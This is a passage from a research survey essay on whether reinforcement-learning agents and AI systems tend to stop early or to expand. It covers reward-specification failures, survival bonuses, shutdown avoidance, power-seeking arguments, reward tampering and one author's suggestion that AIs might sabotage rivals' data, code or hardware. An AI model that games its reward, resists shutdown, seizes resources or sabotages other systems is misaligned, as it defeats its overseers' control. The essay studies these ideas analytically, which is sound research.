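|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never positive | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Same penalty at every step, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned terminal reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Either sign, log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

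When the reward was never negative, the agents kept going until the time limit. When every step carried the same penalty, an agent had no information about which door was right, so it opened the nearest one. This policy is optimal for that reward, and it opens the red door about a quarter of the time.

The learned terminal reward did no better than this with four doors. Jena and colleagues suggest that the agent cannot tell good endings from bad ones, because all endings lead to the same terminal state and much of the reward may come from being there. But they used their own version of the method, which also learned slowly, so the implementation may explain part of the gap.

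The reward that could be positive or negative worked best. To explain why, Jena and colleagues imagine a perfect discriminator that gives 1 for each expert move and −1 for any other. Ending the episode with a wrong move then changes the final reward from 1 to −1, and looping alternately gains and loses reward, so completing the task is always better.

Yet this is the same formula that Kostrikov and colleagues blamed for early finishes. The two findings are compatible, because the argument about a perfect discriminator applies only when the expert's route is compared with routes that copy it almost to the end. An agent at the start of training earns mostly negative rewards, so it may lose least by ending the episode. Ending early does the most harm in tasks where the expert stays alive for as long as possible, which is where Kostrikov and colleagues saw the problem. All five grid worlds had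 a goal to reach, so an early tendency to finish was often useful.

### A test for both errors

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two very small tasks designed to detect these biases. In both, an agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps, or leave for a third state that ends the episode. Each step gives a reward of 1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave.

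They ran three implementations of the same imitation algorithm. Two matched the expert when staying in the episode was right, but did worse than random behaviour in EarlyTerm−, where leaving was right. The third made the opposite error, leaving when it should have stayed. An agent that leaves in EarlyTerm− follows the optimal policy, but it might have left whatever the expert did. Only testing it on the task where staying is right can rule this out.

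The researchers also tested an algorithm that learns a reward from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. Its performance ranged across runs from expert level to no better than random. The implementation compared clips of equal length and ignored endings, so every clip had the same total reward and the comparisons carried no information. The agent therefore kept its random initial reward function, which sometimes happened to favour the right choice.

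### When the time limit counts as an ending

Most training episodes also stop after a fixed number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains that the right way to handle this limit depends on its purpose. If the task has a real deadline, the agent needs to know how much time is left. If the limit only lets the trainer restart the agent from varied positions, the learning algorithm should account for the rewards that would have followed by adding its estimate of the last state's value, which is called bootstrapping.

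Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and could keep walking indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future rewards are worth 100. If the time limit arrives after the next step, an algorithm that bootstraps values the current state at 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. An algorithm that treats the limit as a real ending values it at 1, so it learns conflicting values for the same state depending on when in the episode the robot reaches it. Using bootstrapping, Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper on 200-step episodes, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

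An agent with a time limit can freeze if it can't observe how much time remains. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, but after jumping it is trapped and receives a reward of -1 at every later step. An agent that knows the time waits until the last moment and then jumps. For an agent that doesn't, staying where it is is optimal given what it can observe. Including the remaining time in its observations removes this inactivity.

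In another example, a grid has one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move loses 1 point, staying in place loses nothing, and episodes last three steps. If the agent knows how much time is left and starts too far from both goals, it correctly stays put, because moving would only lose points. An agent without this information sets off anyway. When Pardo and colleagues treated the three-step limit as a training convenience and used bootstrapping, the agent learned to head for the more valuable goal from anywhere on the grid.

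Hopper also learned to freeze when trained without discounting or a clock, actively staying in place to collect the bonus for not falling. With a clock, it learned to hop forward and then dive just before time ran out, which added distance to its score. The dive would lead to a fall if the simulation continued, but nothing after the time limit affected its return.

### Standing still to collect a bonus

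Designers of walking tasks often add a survival bonus, a constant reward for every step in which the body has not fallen. In the standard Humanoid task, the bonus is 5 per step and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. A humanoid that stands still for the whole episode therefore earns 5,000, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, found that these bonuses led their algorithm to policies that stood still for a thousand steps. They describe such policies as likely local optima, meaning that small changes make them worse even though a much better policy exists. Learning to walk requires trying movements that often end in a fall, and a fall after 100 steps loses 4,500 points of bonus.

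They subtracted the bonus during training and restored it when scoring the finished policies. The best humanoids then averaged over 11,500, so standing still, which earns less than 5,000, was not optimal.

The bonus also made some published results hard to interpret. Researchers often report how long an algorithm takes to reach a chosen score, and one earlier group used 2,500 for Humanoid. A body that never takes a step can pass that threshold. Mania and colleagues used 6,000 instead.

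In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) varied the survival bonus given to a two-legged walker. They trained it ten times at each setting and left the bonus out when scoring. With a bonus of 5, the walker balanced and never stepped forward. With no bonus, it fell forward, because a basic walk was too hard to discover. A bonus of 1 worked best by a wide margin.

Reda and colleagues regard both failures as local optima. That seems right for the walker that stood still, since walking without falling would have earned it the same bonus plus a reward for speed.

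Removing the survival bonus stopped the freezing in one study but prevented walking in the other, though the studies used different simulators and learning algorithms. Mania and colleagues suspected that the bonus was originally meant to help policies that choose their actions partly at random, since random movements already make it hard for a body to stand still. A bonus that helps one algorithm may therefore leave another stuck standing still.

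In some of the experiments by Reda and colleagues, the policy chose target angles for the joints and a simple controller moved the joints towards them. This also made the walker more likely to freeze, because one fixed set of angles can hold it upright. The researchers reduced the problem by first training the walker from a wider range of starting poses, then returning to the usual start once it had learned a basic gait.

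### Tetris and Road Runner

A well-known program described in Murphy (2013), *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, paused Tetris just before it would have lost and never resumed. The paper is humorous, but the software was real. The program analysed a short recording of a person playing, looked for values in the game's memory that tended to rise, such as the score, and searched for button presses that would raise them further. It tried out about 40 possible sequences in an emulator, played the best ten frames, and repeated the search. This method did not involve reinforcement learning.

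In Tetris, placing a piece earns a few points, so the program stacked pieces quickly and badly and never completed a line. It could pause because the recording included the Start button, which a player needs to begin the game. Murphy thinks the program probably scored pausing as modest progress, since some values in memory, such as the position in the music, keep rising during a pause. With the board full, pausing scored better than anything else the program tried. Pausing may not have been the best possible move, because the program looked only a few seconds ahead and tested few sequences.

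The same program also paused Bubble Bobble, a game about dinosaurs that trap monsters in bubbles. After about a thousand frames, it found a promising sequence, resumed the game and killed three monsters. Pausing therefore let the program wait for a better option, but in Tetris none came. Murphy did not fix this. He was reluctant to ban the Start button and suggested letting the program skip a turn instead. In another kind of freezing, every sequence the program considered came to consist of pressing nothing. Murphy fixed that by limiting how heavily the program could favour any one pattern.

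Another well-known case, in the game Road Runner, did involve reinforcement learning. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes agents that learn to die at a precise moment on the first level. Dying makes them repeat part of that level, where they earn more points than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. They die in order to keep scoring, so this is closer to survival bias than to termination bias.

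*Trial without Error* calls the trick a local optimum that would never trap a human player. As a remedy, the researchers trained a "blocker" to recognise and prevent actions that lead to death on the first level. They warn that this may not be enough, because an agent exploring at random can find a way of dying that the blocker does not recognise, and then learn to repeat it.

### Language models that stop early

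Some language models have learned to stop early for much the same reason as the agent that opened the nearest door. In one case, He and colleagues rewarded a model with the probability of its whole answer. The logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per token, and no term is positive, so each extra token acts like a per-step penalty and a short answer scores best. When they averaged over tokens instead, the model padded its answers, which resembles survival bias.

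Jin and colleagues trained programming models on confidence rewards, and those models' answers also got shorter, but this case is harder to classify. Short answers may have earned the most reward, or the models may have settled on them because their answers had become too similar for training to find anything better. Switching later to the correctness reward restored much of the lost accuracy.

In programming tasks, if a trainer penalises failed tests without checking that the tests ran, an agent can also avoid the penalty by writing a program that quits before they run. Quitting is then optimal, and to prevent this the trainer has to count a missing result as a failure.

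### How far the cases generalise

The cases in which stopping was optimal are the most likely to recur in more capable systems. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) distinguish a badly specified task from a flaw in the learning algorithm. They argue that correct specification can become more important as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm may find an unintended solution that a weaker one would miss. An agent that receives the same penalty at every step and has no information about the doors should open the nearest one, however capable it is. In contrast, a better algorithm would probably discover that a humanoid gets more reward by walking.

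These cases are a poor guide to how often agents stop. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which announced a public collection of such examples, asked readers to submit missing ones that were clear hacks rather than just poor solutions. A collection made this way leaves out agents that did their tasks as intended, and would tend to leave out agents that got stuck, such as the humanoids that stood still.

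To fix these behaviours, researchers generally changed the reward, the observations or the way episode endings were handled, and then trained a new agent. The results are good evidence about what caused the original behaviour, but much weaker evidence about what the original agent would have done with a new kind of exit or a permanent one.

The conditions that make stopping optimal also occur outside small simulations. A company might penalize an agent for the time or computing power it uses and let the agent decide when a task is finished. If nobody checks the work, the agent gets the highest reward by declaring the task finished at once.

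## The view that neither expansion nor quiescence is the default

Whether a reward is positive or negative can determine whether an agent does best by carrying on or stopping, and Turner and colleagues found that carrying on is better under most possible reward functions. Some philosophers think that counting reward functions in this way shows much less than it appears to. They think we can infer little about whether a rational agent will expand or become quiescent without knowing something about what it wants.

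In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop new technology first, since that would delay the milk. Some people reply that the drawbacks of acquiring resources would be so small for a superintelligence that it would always do so. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already assuming something about the agent's desires.

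Sharadin (2025), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that these arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal. Sharadin argues that existing accounts, such as the view that promoting a goal means making it more probable, do not support the alarming conclusions.

### Desires drawn at random

In Gallow's model, a "world" is a complete way things might turn out, including what the agent does, and the agent's desires assign each world a number. To represent complete ignorance about those desires, Gallow draws the numbers at random. The draws are independent and have the same average, and each is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below it. The agent then takes whichever action has the highest expected value.

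Given any two actions, desires drawn this way are equally likely to favour either one. With more than two actions, some can be more likely than others to be best, but each of n actions has at least a 1/2^(n−1) probability of being best. This minimum is 1/4 for three actions and 1/512 for ten.

Gallow finds three biases, or kinds of action that the agent chooses more often than it would by picking blindly. One is towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose one action has a certain outcome, and two others each have two equally likely outcomes. The average of two random values tends to be closer to the middle than a single value, so the certain action is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. If the values follow a bell curve, it is best about 37% of the time, against 32% for each of the others. Gallow doubts that this bias favours expansion, because an agent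 that enhances its own mind can't foresee what it will choose afterwards, and if the agent is a disruptive presence, its survival may leave more to chance than its death.

Another bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and later choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that would make it take the first prize. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two outcomes, while changing them leads to only one. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping is best two times in three.

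Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Once an agent has dropped a goal, it isn't neglecting a means to anything it still wants. Gallow's calculation seems to avoid at least part of this objection, because the agent compares its options before the change, using the desires it has then.

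The remaining bias is towards keeping later choices open. Suppose a game offers a different prize each day for ten days, and the agent can take that day's prize or wait. The first prize is the best of the ten only one time in ten, so the agent waits on the first day nine times in ten. The same arithmetic applies to Turner and colleagues' end states, but Gallow denies that this is a bias towards survival.

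His counterexample is Russian roulette. In each round, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game or pull the trigger, which has a one in six chance of killing it. If it survives, it chooses again. With nine rounds there are ten plans, and only one of them takes the safe option immediately. An agent that commits in advance to one of these plans, each equally likely, has a nine in ten chance of pulling the trigger at least once. Counting plans this way favors pulling the trigger, since longer plans leave more to chance, but the example shows that an agent can seek more choices without seeking to stay alive.

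### A motor worth building

Resources are useful because they make later actions more effective, but none of Gallow's examples includes an action like gathering resources. Suppose a robot on a long line of squares has ten ticks to move and cares only about where it ends up. The value of each square is drawn at random. If the robot moves at most one square per tick, it can finish on any of 21 squares. If it spends the first tick building a motor that carries it up to ten squares per tick, it can finish on any of 181. The best of those 181 squares is out of reach without the motor 88% of the time, and the rest of the time the robot can reach it either way.

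Gallow's result about pairs still holds here, since a particular plan with the motor and a particular plan without it are equally likely to be the better one if they end on different squares. But the case for expansion is about the first step that most of the best plans share. The example therefore counts against his conclusion that random desires produce no bias towards acquiring resources, at least where resources widen the agent's later choices. The bias towards more choices that he does find also favours the motor.

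The motor could still be a bad idea in other settings. If it took nine ticks to build, it would not extend the robot's range. If its effects were hard to predict, the bias against leaving things to chance would count against it. Gallow's model also allows for the robot to mind the interruption. And a robot that likes one square will probably like the next almost as much, so a slow walk may get it most of what it wants.

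*The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to Gallow differently, deriving the pull towards expansion from premises about an agent's persistence instead of from a distribution of goals. This avoids the argument about random desires, but it requires showing that real agents satisfy the premises.

### When options cannot be ranked by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney takes a position between Gallow's and Bostrom's. Each of an agent's plans leads to the possible final outcomes with certain probabilities, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Like Gallow, Tarsney considers agents with random goals, but he assumes less about them. The distribution of goals must treat all outcomes alike and rule out no pattern of preferences except indifference to everything. The values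 an agent assigns to different outcomes need not be independent.

If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that survival is usually this kind of gain. A dead agent has only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it, and a living agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing.

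That comparison assumes that doing nothing carries no penalty. An agent that incurs a penalty at every step gets less value from sitting still than from being switched off.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option offers everything the other does. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two tools. A shield lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. A lever lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 25%, leaving about 8.3% for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please might value nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, which makes the shield worth 1 and the lever about 0.92. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, which makes the shield worth about 0.11 and the lever 0.25.

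We can't say which tool a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing whether easily pleased agents are more common than demanding ones. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict such choices from these minimal assumptions.

His result is stronger for agents close to absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better than that, whatever the agent wants, and a position very close to it is nearly as good. But trying to get there is risky. Suppose a successful bid for absolute power leads to an outcome worth 1 and a failed bid to one worth 0. An agent whose present prospects are worth 0.3 should try if its chance of success is above 30%, while one whose prospects are worth 0.95 should try only if its chance is above 95%. An agent whose prospects are already good might therefore not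 try to take over the world even if it would probably succeed.

Tarsney thinks that in a world with many powerful rivals, we may be able to predict relatively little about what an agent will do from the fact that power is useful. Seeking power in such a world is risky and can rule out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life. He also leaves open whether the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random.

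### Wanting power at any price

Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence depends on the third claim.

Thorstad is sure that money would be useful to him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the similar point that a state may seek power without trying to destroy every competitor, since it may care at least a little about people elsewhere. These examples involve agents with ordinary human scruples, whereas Bostrom is worried about agents that have none. Thorstad would reply that the lack of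 scruples is a further premise, which the usefulness of power does not support.

He also criticises the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering people, which rests on Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources. Shutdown avoidance explains why people might fail to stop an agent once it is doing harm, but not why it would start doing harm. For example, an agent could want to stay on so that it can save the whales.

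Thorstad then uses the counting method to reach the opposite conclusion. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. In the ten-state example, suppose Dreamland has 81 states and the agent can settle in any of them. Dreamland then contains 81 of the 90 end states, so a state in Dreamland is best for nine reward functions in ten. If the counting argument is sound, developers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland.

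One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all 81 states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply. However, accepting it means giving up the assumption that made shutdown look unlikely, which was that each state counts as a separate candidate for the highest reward.

Thorstad makes a parallel argument about shutdown in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Staying on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole, and we can't tell which goals prevail without knowing how much weight each one has. The worrying cases are also those in which staying on would lead to catastrophe, which would frustrate many goals an agent might have.

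A request to shut down can also change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Suppose an agent values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 0. It then receives an urgent request to stop and concludes that carrying on has a 20% chance of ending in a disaster worth −100. Carrying on is now worth 8 − 20 = −12, so the agent should shut down. Thornley's theorem about shutdown buttons still applies, but the agent's new beliefs have changed which option it prefers.

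This works only if the agent cares about the disaster people have in mind. An agent that wants nothing but paperclips may learn from the request only that somebody is about to interfere. Thorstad accepts that such indifference would defeat his reply, but says that those who expect indifference need to argue for it. He seems right that the argument is incomplete here, though he gives no positive reason to expect agents to care.

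### Fear of a successor

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts much of the standard case for expansion but argues that it also gives AIs a reason for restraint. If people should fear a more capable system with different goals, so should an AI deciding whether to build one.

Giving the successor the same reward would not remove the danger. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paperclips, and it comes to care about bending metal. It then uses the same reward to train a more capable successor, which discovers that casting is faster and comes to care about casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first AI would see it as a rival that wastes metal.

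Exact copies of an agent would have the same goals, but they may still compete if those goals refer to the agent itself, as when each copy wants to personally bend as much metal as possible. Salib expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. Faster hardware would be a safer improvement, but a mind running at a very different speed might also come to want different things.

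Whether an AI holds back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib thinks AIs will most likely gain them in that order, because most people can understand the danger, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that, if the choice is left to AIs, AI progress will level off for a time at around human ability. The prediction concerns agents acting on their own goals, so a system that improves AI because its developers tell it to is not a good test of it.

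An agent might still take the gamble if its prospects were otherwise poor, just as it might bid for absolute power. Restraint about self-improvement also doesn't imply quiescence, because an agent that wanted to remain exactly as it was could still try to control much of what others did. Salib suggests that AIs might try to stop people from building more capable systems by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware.

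### Ten end states with shutdown worth nothing

In the ten-state example, how often shutdown is best depends heavily on the distribution of goals. Shutdown was best one time in ten when its reward came from the same distribution as those of the other nine states. Suppose instead that shutdown is always worth zero, as terminal states usually are in reinforcement learning, and only the other nine rewards vary. Shutdown is then best only if all nine are negative. If each is negative with probability q, independently of the others, the probability that shutdown is best is q⁹.

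| Chance that each other state is negative | Shutdown is best, if the nine are independent | Shutdown is best, if all nine share the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 39% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 91% | 99% |

The 0.2% in the first row is 1/512, the lowest probability that Gallow's theorem allows for any of ten actions. Shutdown does so badly because its value is always average, never unusually high. With independent draws, the probability that shutdown is best exceeds the original one in ten once q is above about 0.77, and exceeds one half once q is above about 0.93. The number of alternatives also matters. With 99 other states instead of nine, and q = 0.99, shutdown is best only 37% of the time.

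In the last column, the nine values are either all positive or all negative. A heavy penalty on every step could cause this, because it would apply wherever the agent went. Each state in the first row is still as likely to be positive as negative, but shutdown is now best half the time instead of once in 512. To predict what the agent will do, we therefore need to know both how often each outcome is bad and whether the outcomes tend to be bad for the same reason.

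### What training does to the draw

*Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form of a counting argument: there are many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Training might provide that reason, because developers choose what to reward and keep the agents that do well.

When shutdown is worth zero, training can easily make it unattractive. Shutdown is best only if the agent values all nine other states negatively, so reliably learning to value just one of them positively is enough to rule it out. Rewarding useful work should therefore tend to keep agents running, although they need not expand.

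In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal compatible with its training. Someone who finds an unattended albino snake could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away. Most people would walk away, although they have never been in this situation, because they have learned something general about stealing and cruelty. Adding more bad options to the list would hardly change that. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

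A general lesson of this kind makes the number of alternatives much less important. If an agent has learned to comply with shutdown requests and applies this lesson in 95% of new situations, it will comply at that rate whether it has nine alternatives or nine thousand. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, its chance of choosing shutdown would keep falling as the number of suitable alternatives grew.

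An agent can also learn the wrong lesson, as the CoinRun agents did when they ignored the coin. The same mistake may then make it fail in many new situations. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that the model could identify what was wrong with the plan, but an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do after long training to reach a goal.

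Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests and thinks adding more could make systems safer. Developers could also train an agent to have no preference about how long it runs. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grids while choosing at random between shorter and longer episodes. In one of his examples, an episode lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button because the extra time lets it collect both coins. The neutral agent presses it about half the time and collects as many coins as it can in whatever time it has. Thorstad objects that it would do the same however many coins the longer episode offered, so there is no limit to how many it could forgo by staying neutral.

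## Whether an agent that wants quiet would act quietly

Suppose training did produce an agent with a quiet goal, such as keeping a room silent. Unlike an agent that wants to cease altogether, this agent would lose something if anyone disturbed the room or switched the agent off. The main dispute about quiet goals is whether such an agent would sit still or try to control everything that might make a noise.

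Suppose an agent values only that its room stays quiet for the next year, which is worth 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. If the agent does nothing, the room stays quiet with probability 0.95. If it fortifies the room with thick walls and a locked door, the probability rises to 0.99. Let c be the disutility of fortifying to the agent, on the same scale. Doing nothing is worth 0.95 and fortifying is worth 0.99 − c, so the agent fortifies whenever c is below 0.04. If acting has no disutility, the agent always fortifies, and it also takes any further step that would raise the probability from 0.99 to 0.999.

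An agent that values only quiet in the room has no reason to limit the building work unless the work disturbs the room. It does not object to the effort, the expense or the trouble for the neighbours.

### Preferences that are never fully satisfied

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would ever be satisfied. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they note that some human preferences, such as the desire for oxygen, can be satisfied. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the air, but hardly anyone hoards oxygen at home. The desire to improve the world has no such limit, so a person with both preferences always wants something more. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have many preferences, and a single insatiable one would make it want all the resources it could get.

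Suppose an agent has ten preferences, and one unit of energy fully satisfies each of the first nine. Once the agent has devoted x units to the tenth, the next unit adds 0.01/x to its utility. That gain shrinks but never reaches zero, so the agent never stops collecting energy if doing so takes nothing from its utility. If collecting each unit subtracts 0.001, however, the agent stops after devoting about ten units to the tenth preference. The argument for expansion therefore depends on easily obtained resources as well as an insatiable preference. Bostrom's self-replicating probes give a reason to expect such resources for an agent with mature technology, but not for a weaker one.

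Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an agent with one simple goal could find uses for more resources. If it only wanted a particular car to be red, it could use them to keep increasing its certainty that the car was red and to build defences against anyone with blue paint. If it wanted the car to stay red until the end of time, it would have reason to prepare for aliens who might arrive in millions of years.

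Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its paperclips is in the same position. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the count is wrong, and each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first recount adds 0.009, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. The agent stops after two recounts if each one also subtracts 0.0001, and it never stops if recounting subtracts nothing.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alex Turner's thesis, gives the example of a superintelligent theorem prover that turns the Earth into computing equipment because more time, security or computing power makes it slightly more likely to settle its conjecture.

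*Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, quotes Steven Pinker's objection that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate anyone. That is true, but an agent can build a wall or recount its paperclips without wanting to dominate anyone.

An agent that could be fully satisfied might still do a lot of damage first. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it might need a whole galaxy to be satisfied, or treat people as a threat because they could build a rival. It would also start on Earth, where the nearest resources are. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to chimpanzees, which are endangered because people want land and wood, even though many people also care about chimpanzees.

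### Keeping a number at 1

In a 2022 paper, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent that already receives the highest possible reward would still use all the energy it could get to protect that reward. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains their argument with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward.

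The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. Its past rewards matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so they don't settle the question. It can test this by holding a paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, and the agent concludes that it should maximise what the camera sees. From then on, its best future is one in which the camera sees a 1 forever. More energy can always reduce the danger from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, so the agent ends up competing with humans for all available energy.

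In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind this conclusion:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It does not begin with a strong conviction that the box matters and the camera doesn't.
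- It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
- Its possible actions include some way of taking over the world.
- It can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

Some agents do not meet these assumptions. For a chess program, the hypothesis that reward comes from winning is much simpler than the hypothesis that it comes from a computer somewhere on Earth. Developers might try to teach other agents a similar belief by showing them papers with false numbers and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". Cohen replies that the agent could conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button.

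Another objection is that training on reward need not produce an agent that aims for reward, as Turner argued in the essay mentioned earlier. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be trying to do, and it could tamper with that evidence. This is a good answer for agents that must discover their goals, but it is weaker for an agent that acts on habits from training without reasoning about where its reward comes from.

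Cohen says an agent that does meet the assumptions would act even for a very small gain, such as raising its chance of maximal reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. People feel that spending energy is bad, but Cohen doesn't see how to build that feeling into an agent that picks actions only to maximise reward.

### Making the world easier to predict

Abram Demski's 2019 short story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine whose makers want accurate forecasts, shows how even a system that only answers questions might interfere with the world. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* summarises the problems in the story. Forecasts change what people do, so the machine can be right by making its forecasts come true. It may also push the world towards predictable outcomes, however bad. One character thinks of Orwell's boot stamping on a human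 face forever as "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

For example, suppose a bank will survive with probability 0.9 if the machine forecasts survival. If the machine forecasts failure, customers will rush to withdraw their money and the bank will fail with probability 0.99. A machine that chooses its forecast for accuracy will forecast failure. The agents that learned to keep a Tetris board tidy because tidy boards are predictable had a similar incentive, though it led to a better outcome.

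The machine behaves this way only if something selects its forecasts for their effects. The machine might plan ahead, or its developers might keep whichever version proves most accurate after people have reacted to the forecasts. Training only on old records, which the forecasts could not have influenced, does not directly reward this behavior.

The real cases are also mixed. States that introduced permanent surnames made their populations easier to tax and conscript, often against local resistance. This is the collection's only example of a push towards predictability, and its author asks readers for others. A forecast can also lead people to act in ways that make it wrong, as in 2014, when a projection of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases helped bring about an international response that kept the number far lower.

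### Lazy agents and their helpers

The obvious remedy is to penalize the agent for effort. If the penalty for fortifying the room is 0.10, fortifying is worth 0.89 and the agent sits still.

Yudkowsky and Soares object in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* that a lazy person may still be happy to create a servant who works hard. Suppose the agent can write a program that does the fortifying, and the effort penalty for writing it is only 0.01. The result is worth 0.98, so the lazy agent still gets its fortress. *Can we just make it lazy?* notes that an agent might even remove its own laziness if that took little effort.

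An agent can also have a modest goal without being averse to effort. Stuart Armstrong's essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes a satisficer as an agent that looks for a plan that is good enough. If it values each paperclip at 1 and its target is an expected value of 9, it is satisfied once it is 90% sure of having made ten. But as the title suggests, becoming a maximiser can be an easy way for it to reach its target.

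In the quiet room, doing nothing is good enough for a satisficer with a target of 0.9. But if new neighbours lower the chance of quiet to 0.85, it has to act. Closing the window might raise the chance to 0.91, and the fortress would still raise it to 0.99. Both meet the target, so the target gives the agent no reason to prefer the quieter plan, and its choice depends on which one it happens to consider first.

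If the effort penalty counted the helper's effort as well as the agent's own, the penalty for the fortress would be 0.11 and the fortress would no longer be worthwhile. Turner's thesis develops a broader penalty, called attainable utility preservation, which roughly penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. It would penalise the agent for walls and locks that increased its control over the building, even if a helper installed them. Turner showed that the method scales to an environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die. That environment is much simpler than a building full of people, and the designer still has to make the penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from fortifying.

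*Mild optimization* describes an ideal agent that, when asked to paint one car pink, paints it and stops. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers could train an AI to talk and act like a lazy person, or penalise it for doing too much on practice problems. They predict that this superficial fix would not last as the system became capable enough to cure cancer and modify itself. Their main reason is that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than "push a little, but not too much, and don't build anything that pushes harder". They say past research has repeatedly shown this. They may be right, but this is a judgement about which kinds of mind are easy to build, and they offer no experiment that tests it.

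An agent might have a more natural reason to limit its planning if it counts its own computation as part of the world it cares about. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* tentatively suggests that designers might use this to produce mild behaviour. If the agent's computer is in the quiet room and its fan gets louder as it plans, then long calculations about walls and locks disturb the quiet. The agent could move the computer to another room, though, so the goal would have to count noise there too.

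### Thermostats that do not build mining empires

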